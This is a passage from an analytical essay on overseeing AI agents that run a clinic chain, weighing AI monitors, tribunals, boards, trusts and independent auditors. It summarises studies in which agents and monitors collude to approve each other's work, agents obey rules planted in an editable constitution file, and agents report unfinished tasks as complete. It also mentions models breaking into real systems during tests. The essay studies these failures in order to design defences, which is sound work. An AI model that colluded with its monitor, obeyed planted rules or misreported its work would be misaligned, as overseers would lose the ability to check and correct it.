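Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what it takes to stop this behavior once it has begun. He saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents that had started to approve each other's work without the log, then resumed each one with a single thing changed. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents still approved:

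| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, so the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each approval without the log costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

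Pairs that had never received the reward did not collude, so the reward started the behavior and the agents' memories kept it going. When one agent was replaced with a different company's model while the reward continued, the new agent always began by following the rule, but the pair was colluding again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

Removing the length limit so that the agents could send complete logs worked immediately. Cahyono also started planting faulty work at the same time, and agents that had been colluding rejected it in 133 of 135 cases. Because the two changes came together, this does not prove that planted faults would break up collusion without the logs. The experiment also used three fairly cheap models on one artificial task, for only a few rounds at a time. Still, it is a good reason to check that a monitor can see complete records before punishing it for bad verdicts.

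### A monitor with nothing at stake

Nobody can yet detect collusion reliably. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested monitors of agents' decisions, and the best one caught 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that neither agents' conversations nor their actions are enough to reveal every case. The clinics would do better to give their monitor as little reason to collude as possible.

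The monitor should judge only whether a decision broke a rule, and someone else should decide what happens to the agents. The monitor's instructions should not mention replacing the agents. It still needs to know which decisions are urgent, but a rule to block any lease termination can establish that without mentioning the agents' future.

The monitor might infer the consequences anyway, so the chain should test whether they affect its verdicts. It could run 100 old cases twice, once with the usual instructions and once with an added sentence saying that the agents will be shut down if the monitor finds a breach. If the added sentence makes the verdicts more lenient, the monitor has the disposition that the Berkeley researchers reported, and the chain should try another model. The test takes little effort and doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts.

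The chain should also reward the monitor for how many planted breaches it finds and for examining the records that the rules require, and give little weight to its overall accuracy. *PROVE* trains models on a similar principle, rewarding verdicts that rest on verified evidence, and found no detectable change in how often the models completed their tasks. A monitor rewarded only for finding breaches might report ones that didn't happen, so the chain should also penalize false alarms.

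Finally, the monitor should have no working relationship with the agents. Claudius and its supervisor in Anthropic's shop could chat all night, and the models in the Berkeley study were most lenient toward partners they had worked well with. The clinic agents could submit their decisions and records in a fixed format, with no way to argue the case in conversation. The monitor could start each case with the rules and the tribunal's past rulings, but no memory of earlier exchanges.

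A monitor with no memory could easily overlook a clinic that is closing gradually. To prevent that, the chain can give the monitor several months of appointment and staffing records with each case, taken directly from the clinics' systems rather than from the agents' summary.

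## How are interpreters captured, and what has been shown to prevent it?

Interpreters were vulnerable to capture before AI monitors existed. Auditors have been lenient with the clients who pay them, and regulators with the industries that might hire them next. Unlike an interpreter that shares the agents' errors, a captured interpreter can find and report a breach but has a reason not to. Economists have a simple way to calculate how large a reward for reporting would outweigh that reason.

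### The price of silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; final version 1986) models an organization with a principal who owns it, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. At the clinics, these would be the founders, the operating agents and the interpreter. In the model, the agent may pay the supervisor to stay silent. Tirole argued that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and the information they pass on.

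A simplified version of the model gives a condition for preventing the deal. It includes a cost of passing benefits to the supervisor, as many later models do. Suppose the supervisor has proof of a breach, which he can reveal or hide but cannot forge. His choice depends on three quantities:

- S is the agent's stake, meaning what it loses if the proof comes out.
- k is what it costs the agent to pass one unit of benefit to the supervisor. Secret payments are usually wasteful, so k is normally above 1.
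- R is the supervisor's reward for reporting.

The agent will give up at most S to keep the proof hidden. If it gives up all of S, the supervisor receives S/k. No bribe that the agent is willing to pay can therefore beat the reward if

R ≥ S/k

If the agent has 100 at stake and must spend 1.25 for each unit the supervisor receives, the supervisor can receive at most 100/1.25 = 80, so the reward for reporting must be at least 80. If the reward were 79, the agent could spend 99.5 and the supervisor would receive 79.6, leaving both slightly better off than if the supervisor had reported.

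The principal can also change the other two quantities. If secret payments became twice as wasteful, k would be 2.5 and a reward of 40 would be enough. If a proven breach led to a correction instead of the agent's dismissal, the stake might fall to 40, and a reward of 32 would be enough with k at its original value. But agents with less to lose from exposure also have less reason to avoid breaches.

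The condition depends on proof that nobody can forge. A supervisor who could invent evidence might do so to collect the reward, or to extort money from an innocent agent. The condition also assumes that the supervisor has already looked for evidence. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to look. They find that the principal can ignore this kind of deal when supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. That favors AI monitors, which can read a record in seconds, over a trustee who would need a week to learn anything useful and is therefore easier to pay not to look.

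### Bribes without money

Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company, which removes the most obvious bribe. But a trustee may still want reappointment when her one-year term ends, access to unreleased models and the people who build them, or the prestige of the seat. She can be captured without anyone offering her a deal, if she expects awkward questions to make her less welcome.

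Benefits like these can cost a company very little. Dinner with the chief executive, for example, may mean a lot to the guest. If each unit of benefit costs half a unit to provide, k is 0.5, and a stake of 100 calls for a reward of 200. The formula overstates the danger because a company has limited prestige to hand out, but it shows why banning payments of money is not enough.

Trustees also get no bonus for objecting, only a clear conscience and perhaps a better reputation. Both may matter a great deal to people who already have distinguished careers, which is a reasonable argument for appointing such people. A trust agreement can help by giving trustees a right to things management might otherwise provide as a favor, such as access to certain records.

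An AI monitor has no career to protect, but whoever controls it can change its verdicts without offering it anything. At the clinics, the agents could capture it in several ways:

- They could train it on past cases in which every approved chat counts as a correct decision.
- They could add a sentence to its prompt telling it to treat chat as primary care unless the patient objects.
- They could install an update that flags fewer breaches and describe it as a way to reduce false alarms.
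- They could try ten monitors and keep the one that interrupts the fewest bookings.

The last of these can happen without bad intent. Agents trying to serve patients quickly will treat every alert as a delay, so the monitor with the fewest alerts will look like the best product. Tirole's condition does not help here, because whoever controls the monitor's training also sets its reward. The agents should have no access to the monitor's training data, prompt or version settings, and no say in which monitor the chain buys. They also should not rate its performance, since a monitor and agents that grade each other can trade good reviews.

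### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on capture comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, so a strict auditor could expect to lose clients. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement for two years. They assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid the auditors from a common pool, and had other people re-check some of the measurements. The remaining plants kept the old system for comparison.

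Duflo and colleagues found that under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the government's limit for particulate matter, a harmful kind of air pollution, when 59% were. This means the auditors passed at least 52 of every 100 plants when they should have failed them. The readings they reported tended to fall just below the limit.

Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, with a large drop in the share of plants falsely reported as compliant. The plants also cut their emissions, which matters more because honest reports are of little use to people living with the pollution if it doesn't fall.

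The change affected both sides of Tirole's condition. Plants had less to offer for a favorable report because they could not choose their auditors, and auditors had more to gain from an accurate report because they expected a re-check. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the main comparison cannot show how much each part contributed. A company that copies only one part, such as paying its chosen auditor through an intermediary, should not expect the same results.

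### What AI companies could copy

AI companies mostly choose their own outside evaluators, the practice that undermined the audits in Gujarat, and they also decide what to show them. A closer copy of the experiment would have every large developer pay into a common fund. A body that none of them controls would assign evaluators at random, and a second evaluator would repeat a sample of the first one's tests.

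The lottery would be hard to run at first, because few organizations have the skills to evaluate the most advanced models, and some of their staff know the people they would be assessing. A factory auditor can also use the same method to sample chimneys at different factories, whereas an evaluator may need weeks to understand how one AI company trains its models. Longer assignments of perhaps two years would reduce the time spent learning about new companies, as long as the company being evaluated could neither end them early nor renew them.

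Someone with authority would probably have to impose the system, since a company that gains from choosing its auditor has little reason to give up that choice. Even good evidence needs promoting, and according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programs, the researchers kept pressing their findings on Indian government agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

The bigger difference is that Gujarat had a numerical limit. Two honest people who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests carelessness or fraud. Interpreters may honestly disagree about whether chat counts as "affordable primary care", and a re-check would not show which of them the agents had captured. It could still test the facts behind a ruling. If the clinics' auditor reports that every building had a nurse in March, a second auditor can check the payroll or visit the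 buildings.

The chain could therefore use the Gujarat design to establish facts and leave the tribunal to interpret the charter. The founders' fund could pay three outside firms, assign one at random to each clinic, and send a different firm to recheck one clinic in ten. It could also look for results that cluster just inside a limit. If the rule requires a visit within seven days and half the reported waits are exactly seven, someone should check those waits against the appointment calendar.

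### Who controls the evidence

An interpreter can end up serving the agents without being bribed if the agents decide what it sees. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. If a tribunal knows only what the agents tell it, they have most of the real authority even though the tribunal has the formal authority.

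Anthropic's dealings with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, illustrate both the problem and some progress on it. Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls "a voluntary framework" for addressing catastrophic risks. METR has reviewed parts of several of these reports. This example comes from a company run by people, although its AI models do a growing share of the research under review.

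The first of METR's two reviews of the August 2026 report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on October 20. It was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

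Someone who read only the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. The examples may have been sensitive for good reasons, and Anthropic did let METR describe how they affected its opinion, but readers had to trust that description.

The November work went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week study in which METR, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, but that METR still got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

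Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, but were much less sure of that.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

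Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and better than most companies' reasons for secrecy. If the redacted pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was studying. But the same redactions can also benefit Anthropic commercially by keeping its methods from competitors. Anthropic decides what to redact, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced its decisions.

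Redaction need not be heavy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The November study was about the speed of a company's research, which is probably what a developer most wants to keep from its competitors.

### Has Anthropic captured METR?

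METR depends on AI companies for access, and its website acknowledges that they also let it use their models for free. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with a flat no. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

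METR can see some of what Anthropic does and give an opinion on it, but it cannot order or enforce changes. Access can also influence evaluators, because Anthropic can give more of it to those it finds pleasant to deal with.

The charge of capture is harder to support. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, and in August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, so it does not need any one company's fees. It also works with several developers, so losing one would hurt it less. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing its host would be unlikely to call the host's report "far from adequate". This evidence cannot show what METR may have chosen to leave out, but its published record suggests an evaluator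 with limited access more than one that has stopped trying.

Having to prepare evidence for an outsider has also led a company to find an incident it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search found three. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

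The terms of access have since improved. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff had begun to receive nearly the same internal access as its own risk team. The company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but the right to redact can give it much of the same control if it covers the evidence that matters.

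### A threshold the company judged for itself

The November reviews also concerned a specific promise in Anthropic's policy, which sets a threshold for the automation of AI research. One way to meet it is for AI to help double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. Anthropic wrote this test, and the contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an "updated threshold" among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic had therefore recently revised a standard that it had to meet itself, whether or not the revision made the standard easier.

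In the public version of the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. But in the private version, which Brinsa quotes, the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

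A figure just inside a limit proves little by itself, because an honest estimate close to a threshold will sometimes fall just below it. The auditors in Gujarat also reported readings just below a limit, but they did so at plant after plant, and re-checks showed that the readings were false. The better criticism is that "less than 2" gave the public much less information than "about 2, and we are not sure which side" would have.

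In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that, on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

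Anthropic announced its own decision on November 10, in an amended application to sell shares. It had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR could not publish some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models.

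Anthropic was judging itself, but it decided against its apparent interest. It may have taken its policy seriously, or the admission may have required little of it. Under the policy, the company plans to do more security research, test models more and record AI development more closely once it meets the threshold, but it wrote that it could not commit to following its stricter recommendations for the industry "unilaterally". In Tirole's terms, honesty is easier when the stake is small. If meeting the threshold had required a year's pause, both the decision and the argument about 1.97 might have gone differently.

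In all this work, METR was reviewing safety commitments and claims about risk. Nobody had asked it to rule on whether faster AI research counts as "responsible development" under Anthropic's purpose clause, and it did not. The threshold is much easier to apply than the clause because it contains a number, yet people who had seen the same private data disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop while they depend on opaque judgment, and that companies seldom make claims clear enough for an outsider to verify. Compliance with a purpose clause as broad as Anthropic's is even harder for an outsider to verify.

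### Making secrecy costly

The clinics will have reasons to withhold evidence, some of them good. Patients' records are confidential, and a landlord who learned which leases the chain most needed could raise the rent. But the agents should not decide what the interpreter sees or what it may publish.

One tribunal member could read everything and decide what to redact after hearing the agents' reasons. The tribunal could also publish a list of what it withheld, as METR did, and set a date for reconsidering each item. A technique that would help a competitor now may be common knowledge in two years, leaving little reason to keep it secret.

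The tribunal will not get all the evidence it asks for, because agents will refuse, delay or lose some of it. A missing payroll file, for example, could leave the tribunal with no proof of a breach, so the agents would gain from losing it. The charter could remove that incentive by keeping a building's closure on hold until the tribunal has the records it asked for.

A company can always end voluntary access, however the agreement is worded. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally compel the company to hand over what it knows. Congress would get evidence without depending on the company's goodwill, though its members might leak or misunderstand trade secrets. The clinics' founders cannot issue subpoenas, but if a contract gave the tribunal a right to the records, the tribunal could ask a judge to compel the chain to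 produce them.

### An interpreter nobody can remove

Most of these remedies make the interpreter harder to influence. Taken far enough, they mean that nobody can influence it even when it is wrong. Suppose the clinics' tribunal has its own money, full access to the records and members who serve for life. It might decide that "affordable" means free, and bankrupt the chain within a year. Or it might come to admire technology and rule that patients don't need nurses. Either ruling would leave patients as unprotected as if the agents had made it, even though nobody had bribed the tribunal.

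Fixed terms are the usual compromise. If five members each serve a single five-year term and one leaves each year, none of them has to worry about reappointment. Taking over the tribunal through appointments would require three vacancies, and a majority that misread the charter would lose its seats in time. But members whose terms are ending start to think about their next job. The founders could bar former members from working for the chain or its investors for a few years, but would probably have to pay members more to accept that.

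Published reasons also help outsiders notice gradual change, since an interpreter rarely abandons a mission in one ruling. The tribunal might accept chat for rashes, then for fevers, and two years later for chest pain, citing the previous case each time. Each ruling might seem reasonable on its own, but the patients' association could compare each year's rulings with the original charter and see how far the tribunal had moved. Reasons are weaker evidence when an AI system writes them, because it can argue fluently for almost any verdict, and its argument may have had little to do with how it reached the verdict.

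The power to remove tribunal members is the hardest to assign. If the agents or investors hold it, they can threaten members over any ruling they dislike. A separate body, such as a panel of doctors with no ties to the chain, would be safer. But if the panel can dismiss a member for misreading "primary care", it has to decide what the term means. The panel then becomes the real interpreter, and someone would have to check it.

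The founders can limit this problem by treating misconduct and mistakes differently. The panel could dismiss a member who took a bribe, concealed an interest or refused to hear cases, since it can judge these without interpreting the charter. If the charter was honestly misread, the founders, or whoever inherits their power to amend it, could instead make it clearer. They could write that primary care includes access to a physical examination, and the tribunal would have to apply the new words. This is Hoadly's remedy, and it works only while someone outside the chain can amend the charter and is paying attention.

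An AI monitor needs less protection from removal than a tribunal does. It has no career to protect, and a chain that keeps the old version can restore it within minutes if the new one is worse. Making the monitor permanent would be dangerous, because a faulty rule could affect 100,000 decisions a day until somebody had the authority to change it. The tribunal should be able to replace the monitor at any time, provided it first runs the new version on old cases and publishes how many verdicts changed. The agents should be able to report faults in the monitor but not switch it off.

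## How can several interpreters be combined?

A monitor and a tribunal already form a small combined interpreter if the monitor sends cases to the tribunal and the tribunal can replace the monitor. The monitor can read all of the clinics' 100,000 daily decisions, but it may misread "care" in the same way every time. The tribunal can give a reading that a court will enforce, but only in the few disputes that reach it. Boards and purpose trusts also have authority, but they often learn about a plan from whoever wants them to approve it.

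Each added interpreter can delay a good decision, and every interpreter may check less carefully because it assumes another is checking. So whether a combination works depends on the rules that connect its members. Three designs published in 2026 are attempts at such rules for AI agents.

### Dividing powers among agents

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes an economy in which AI agents with different owners work together. The agents write the working rules, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge the results. Each rule is a *smart contract*, a program that runs automatically when its conditions are met. It is stored on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can secretly change.

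People write the constitution and the voting procedures, and no agent can change either. At least five agents must sponsor a proposal. The agents then debate it and rank all the options, and at least 60% of the agents must vote. Software checks the winning proposal against the constitution, and an agent called the Codifier turns it into a contract. The agent that does the work must lock in a record of what it did before anyone evaluates the work, so that it cannot invent a record later.

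The human judges sit on an Override Panel, which needs at least five members to make a decision. The panel can freeze work, punish an agent's owner and amend the constitution. Nobody may judge a case that involves their own agent.

Ruan (2026) published a broader version a month earlier in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*. A Human Committee of stakeholders, ethicists and lawyers writes a charter. For each job, agents divide the work into tasks and negotiate a contract, software carries out the contract, and people review the outcome. Both papers come from the NetX Foundation, which is building a blockchain for this purpose, but Ruan concedes that a single organization could manage with an ordinary database. For the clinics, a database that the tribunal controls would probably be enough.

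The AAM/5C model in Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), designed for the computer systems of large companies, divides the powers more finely. An AI agent proposes an action but cannot carry it out. A rules engine, ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input, decides whether the company's policies allow the action. A separate service then issues a single-use permit that lasts less than a second. A checkpoint in front of the bank account or database compares the permit with the action and refuses anything that doesn't match.

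In Goujon's model, people write the policies. One person drafts a policy, two others must sign it, and nobody may audit a policy they drafted. A person must also approve any irreversible action.

There is very little evidence that any of this works. Ruan and Zhang planned to run 200 agents through 200 rounds under four arrangements, but had finished only small pilots with mock contracts when they published. Even the full experiment replaces the human judges with fixed decision rules. Its test for collusion uses five agents that submit identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge is the easiest case to detect.

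Ruan follows one invented job, a bank's cross-border accounts, through the design on paper, and writes that the paper's tables show internal coherence rather than outside validation. Goujon reports no measurements, but argues that it follows from the design that every action that passes the checkpoint has a permit and a log entry. This holds only if the checkpoint works and covers every route to the bank account, nobody has stolen a key, and the action doesn't change after the check.

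### Can software make a forbidden rule impossible?

Ruan and Zhang make the stronger claim that unconstitutional legislation is "impossible, not merely punishable", because software checks every proposal before it takes effect. The software checks that each proposal stays within budget, requires only abilities the agents have, keeps the three powers separate, and has consistent dependencies between its tasks.

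The claim is nearly right for a spending limit. If the software works and refuses every contract above $1 million, no such contract takes effect. People could also write "no agent may end a lease" into the constitution, and software could enforce that rule.

But the clinics' closure plan would pass all four checks. It costs less than the present arrangement, the agents can end leases and send messages, no agent takes over a judge's job, and the steps come in a sensible order. The plan may still breach the charter, because none of the checks covers what "primary care" means.

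The chain could add a fifth check in which an AI model reads the charter. That would make the promise much weaker, because if the model missed one breach in ten, the contract would automatically carry out one forbidden plan in ten. A check of one contract at a time could also miss a closure spread over 30 contracts.

The claim also depends on who does the checking. Ruan and Zhang assume that the Codifier and three other administrative agents are trustworthy, and leave attacks on them to future work. In Ruan's design, the agent that compares a new contract with the charter belongs to the rule-writing branch, so that branch reviews its own rules before people see them. Ruan acknowledges that such agents concentrate a lot of trust.

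Goujon is more careful about the same problem and limits his guarantee to what the policies can express. A rules engine can apply a maximum discount exactly as written, but for a phrase like "affordable primary care", it could apply only someone's translation of the phrase into rules.

His most useful rule for the clinics is that an approval may rest only on facts that someone other than the agent has confirmed. An agent's statements about itself can make a decision stricter but never more lenient. In his example, a sales agent proposes a discount and scores how well it fits the company's goals. A low or missing score reduces the maximum discount the agent may offer, but a high score changes nothing. Likewise, the clinics' interpreter could act at once if the agents admitted that 300 patients would lose access to care, but it would need to check the appointment records before accepting a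 report that nobody would.

### Who reads first, and who may approve?

Most cases go no further than the first interpreter. If the monitor reads every decision and the tribunal hears three disputes a year, the monitor's reading of the charter applies to nearly every patient. The tribunal's rulings affect those patients only if the monitor's rules are updated to reflect them. When a case does reach the tribunal, its members should decide what the charter means before they see the monitor's verdict, because a confident score could easily sway them.

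The chain also needs a rule for whether one interpreter's objection is enough to stop a decision. Suppose two interpreters each miss 10% of breaches and wrongly object to 1% of proper decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can stop a decision, only 1% of breaches get through, but they stop about 2% of proper decisions. If both have to object, they stop almost no proper decisions, but 19% of breaches get through. If the interpreters tend to miss the same breaches, more than 1% will get through even when either can stop a decision, up to a maximum of 10%.

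Either interpreter should be able to halt a closure, because delaying one does little harm. The same rule would work poorly for bookings, where stopping 2% of proper decisions would disrupt care every day.

The monitor should be able to pause a closure but not approve one. If its approval counted, any breach it missed would be authorized, and the agents could cite that authorization to anyone who objected later. The distinction matters less for bookings, which have to go ahead when the monitor raises no objection, but its silence should still not protect the agents if a patient later complains.

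### What happens when nobody answers?

In Ruan and Zhang's design, software freezes suspicious work automatically, so the work can stop even if the Override Panel never responds. Ruan gives negotiating agents a time limit. If they cannot agree, a mediator agent tries to narrow the dispute, and after that the Human Committee can impose terms or cancel the job. In Goujon's model, a lack of response counts as a refusal, except for minor kinds of action that the rules engine has approved in advance.

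Treating no answer as a refusal suits payments better than health care. If the monitor crashed on a Monday morning and every booking had to wait for a permit, the chain would be refusing care to people who need it. When the monitor doesn't answer, the clinics should default to preserving the care patients already have, so that bookings continue and buildings stay open.

Even this needs an exception, because a building with a gas leak has to close immediately. In an emergency, the agents could close a building for up to 72 hours. It would then reopen unless a safety inspector extended the closure.

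People who oppose a closure could also exploit the rule by stalling while the chain pays rent on a building that hardly anyone uses. The tribunal should therefore have a deadline, perhaps 60 days, after which substitute members take over the case. The building would stay open in the meantime, but nobody could win by keeping the tribunal from meeting.

Disagreements are easier to settle if each body decides a different question. The board decides whether a plan is wise, and the tribunal decides whether the charter allows it. A closure needs approval from both. The board then cannot outvote the tribunal on what "care" means, and the tribunal cannot make the board adopt a plan merely because the charter permits it.

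### Later cases and changes to the charter

A ruling should bind the agents and the monitor in later cases with the same important facts. Without this rule, the agents could bring back the closure plan every month until the tribunal's membership changed or the patients' association ran out of money. The tribunal should be free to overturn its own rulings if it publishes its reasons, because a bad ruling would otherwise last as long as the charter.

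A temporary pause should not count as a ruling, because whoever ordered it may have heard only one side. The monitor's verdicts should not count as rulings either, because the chain would then add as many as 100,000 precedents a day that no person had read.

Amending the charter is a separate power, and two of the three designs give it to people who also settle disputes. Ruan and Zhang's Override Panel can both judge cases and amend the constitution. Ruan's Human Committee helps write the charter and breaks deadlocks over contracts. This makes some sense because people who see a rule fail are well placed to repair it, but a judge who can amend the text can also change it to fit the reading they prefer.

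The combination also gives people more reason to bribe the Override Panel. Ruan and Zhang have its members post a bond and calculate that bribing enough of them would cost 67% to 80% of a job's value. They call this economically irrational, but someone who could take the job's whole value would still make a profit. Members also lose the bond only if someone discovers the bribe and two-thirds of the panel vote to confiscate the bond, which is unlikely if most of them have been bribed.

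Goujon requires two people to sign a looser policy before it takes effect, but lets either of them impose a stricter limit alone and at once, which others formally confirm later. This works well for numerical limits, but it can be hard to tell whether a change in wording loosens or tightens a policy. An amendment that reads "primary care includes care by chat" seems to add a service, but the agents could use it to stop providing the others. The clinics should therefore use the slower, two-signature procedure for any change to the purpose clause.

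The agents must not be able to edit the charter or the monitor's copy of it. Ruan recounts a 2026 experiment, *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers probed six AI agents for two weeks. One attack put harmful rules into an editable "constitution" file, and about half of the agents that received the rules obeyed them.

Once the founders have gone, the clinics' trustees and the patients' association could jointly hold the power to amend the charter. The board and the tribunal could propose changes but not vote on them. Ninety days' notice would give patients time to object, and no amendment should apply to a case that the tribunal is already hearing. The trustees and the association might not agree, so the charter could keep some outdated wording for years.

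### The four designs compared

The entries below for boards, trusts and courts draw mostly on organizations run by people, while those for monitors draw mostly on experiments.

| Design | Speed | Access to facts | Independence | Power to enforce | Main way of failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human board | Days to months | Can demand records, but mostly reads what management prepares | Depends on who chooses the directors | Can order changes and replace the agents | Relies on the agents' account of events |
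| Purpose trust | Weeks to months | Whatever the trust agreement provides | Strong against investors, weaker against founders | Indirect, by replacing directors | Learns too late or leaves its power unused |
| Court or outside tribunal | Weeks or months for a tribunal, often years for a court | A court can compel evidence, but a tribunal needs a contract | Strong for a court; a tribunal depends on who pays and appoints it | A court can punish disobedience, but a tribunal needs a court's help | Nobody brings the case in time |
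| AI monitor | Seconds | Every record that reaches it | Depends on who controls its model, rules and records | Only through software that blocks actions | Misreads vague words or shares the agents' errors |

A monitor and a court have nearly opposite strengths, so they make a better pair than a board and a trust, which are both slow and can both depend on the agents for facts. A tribunal is useful between the monitor and the court because it can rule within weeks and already knows the charter.

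Combining all four would be expensive, mostly because of staff. Goujon's middle estimate for governing a computer system with 500 components is about €450,000 a year, with 60% going to staff and 7% to running the AI models. He assumed these figures rather than measuring them, and in his pessimistic case the savings from automation do not cover the cost. A small chain of clinics might have to share a tribunal with others.

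### From first flag to final ruling

Suppose the chain has twelve clinics and the agents want to close all of them. The trustees have appointed a board of five, and a panel of doctors has appointed a tribunal of five. The bank and the landlords have agreed not to act on any closure without the tribunal's digital signature.

The agents file the plan as a "scheduling update". The monitor gets its records directly from the clinics' systems, finds twelve lease terminations in the plan, and flags it. A shared error could prevent the flag if the monitor, like the agents, treats chat as a full replacement for a clinic. Collusion could also prevent it if the monitor has learned to be lenient with the agents. The chain can guard against both with ordinary software that pauses every lease termination, whether or not the monitor flags it. That software would miss a plan to keep the leases and let the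 nurses leave one by one, which only staffing figures or a complaint to the tribunal would reveal.

The pause takes effect at once. By Wednesday, a tribunal member has confirmed it and extended it to staffing, because a building without nurses is effectively closed. Bookings continue, including those made by chat. The pause could still fail if the agents find a way around it, for example through a landlord who never agreed to wait for the signature.

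Over the next two weeks, an outside firm chosen by lot checks the payroll, visits the clinics and interviews 200 patients. It finds that chat would serve about 70% of visits well, while the rest have to happen in person. The agents report more favorable figures because they count every finished chat as a problem solved. Ruan notes that in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported tasks as complete when they were not, so the firm also checks what happened to the patients afterwards. The main danger is capture, since a firm that hopes for more work might accept the agents' count. A second firm therefore repeats some of the checks, as in the Gujarat audits.

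The board votes next. If the directors reject the plan, the case ends without a ruling, which saves time. Suppose they approve it by three votes to two because it would cut fees by a fifth. If some directors had helped design the plan, self-judging could return. The vote would also be a weak check if the directors had read only the agents' summary. The trustees could replace the directors, but probably not before the tribunal's deadline.

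The tribunal hears the case in the seventh week. The agents point to the lower fees, and the patients' association points to the care that chat cannot provide. A nurse describes patients whose illness she noticed only when they walked in.

The tribunal rules, by four votes to one, that chat can be primary care for a patient who does not need to see anyone in person. For patients who do, the charter requires an in-person visit at a price and distance they can manage. The plan includes no such visits, so it breaches the charter. The dissenting member thinks the chain could meet its duty by paying other clinics to see these patients. The agents may still propose something smaller, such as closing two buildings that are each a short walk from another clinic.

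An error by the tribunal would be the hardest failure to correct, because a court will rarely reopen the case. But the tribunal's reasons are public, so the association or the trustees can propose an amendment if they think it misread the charter.

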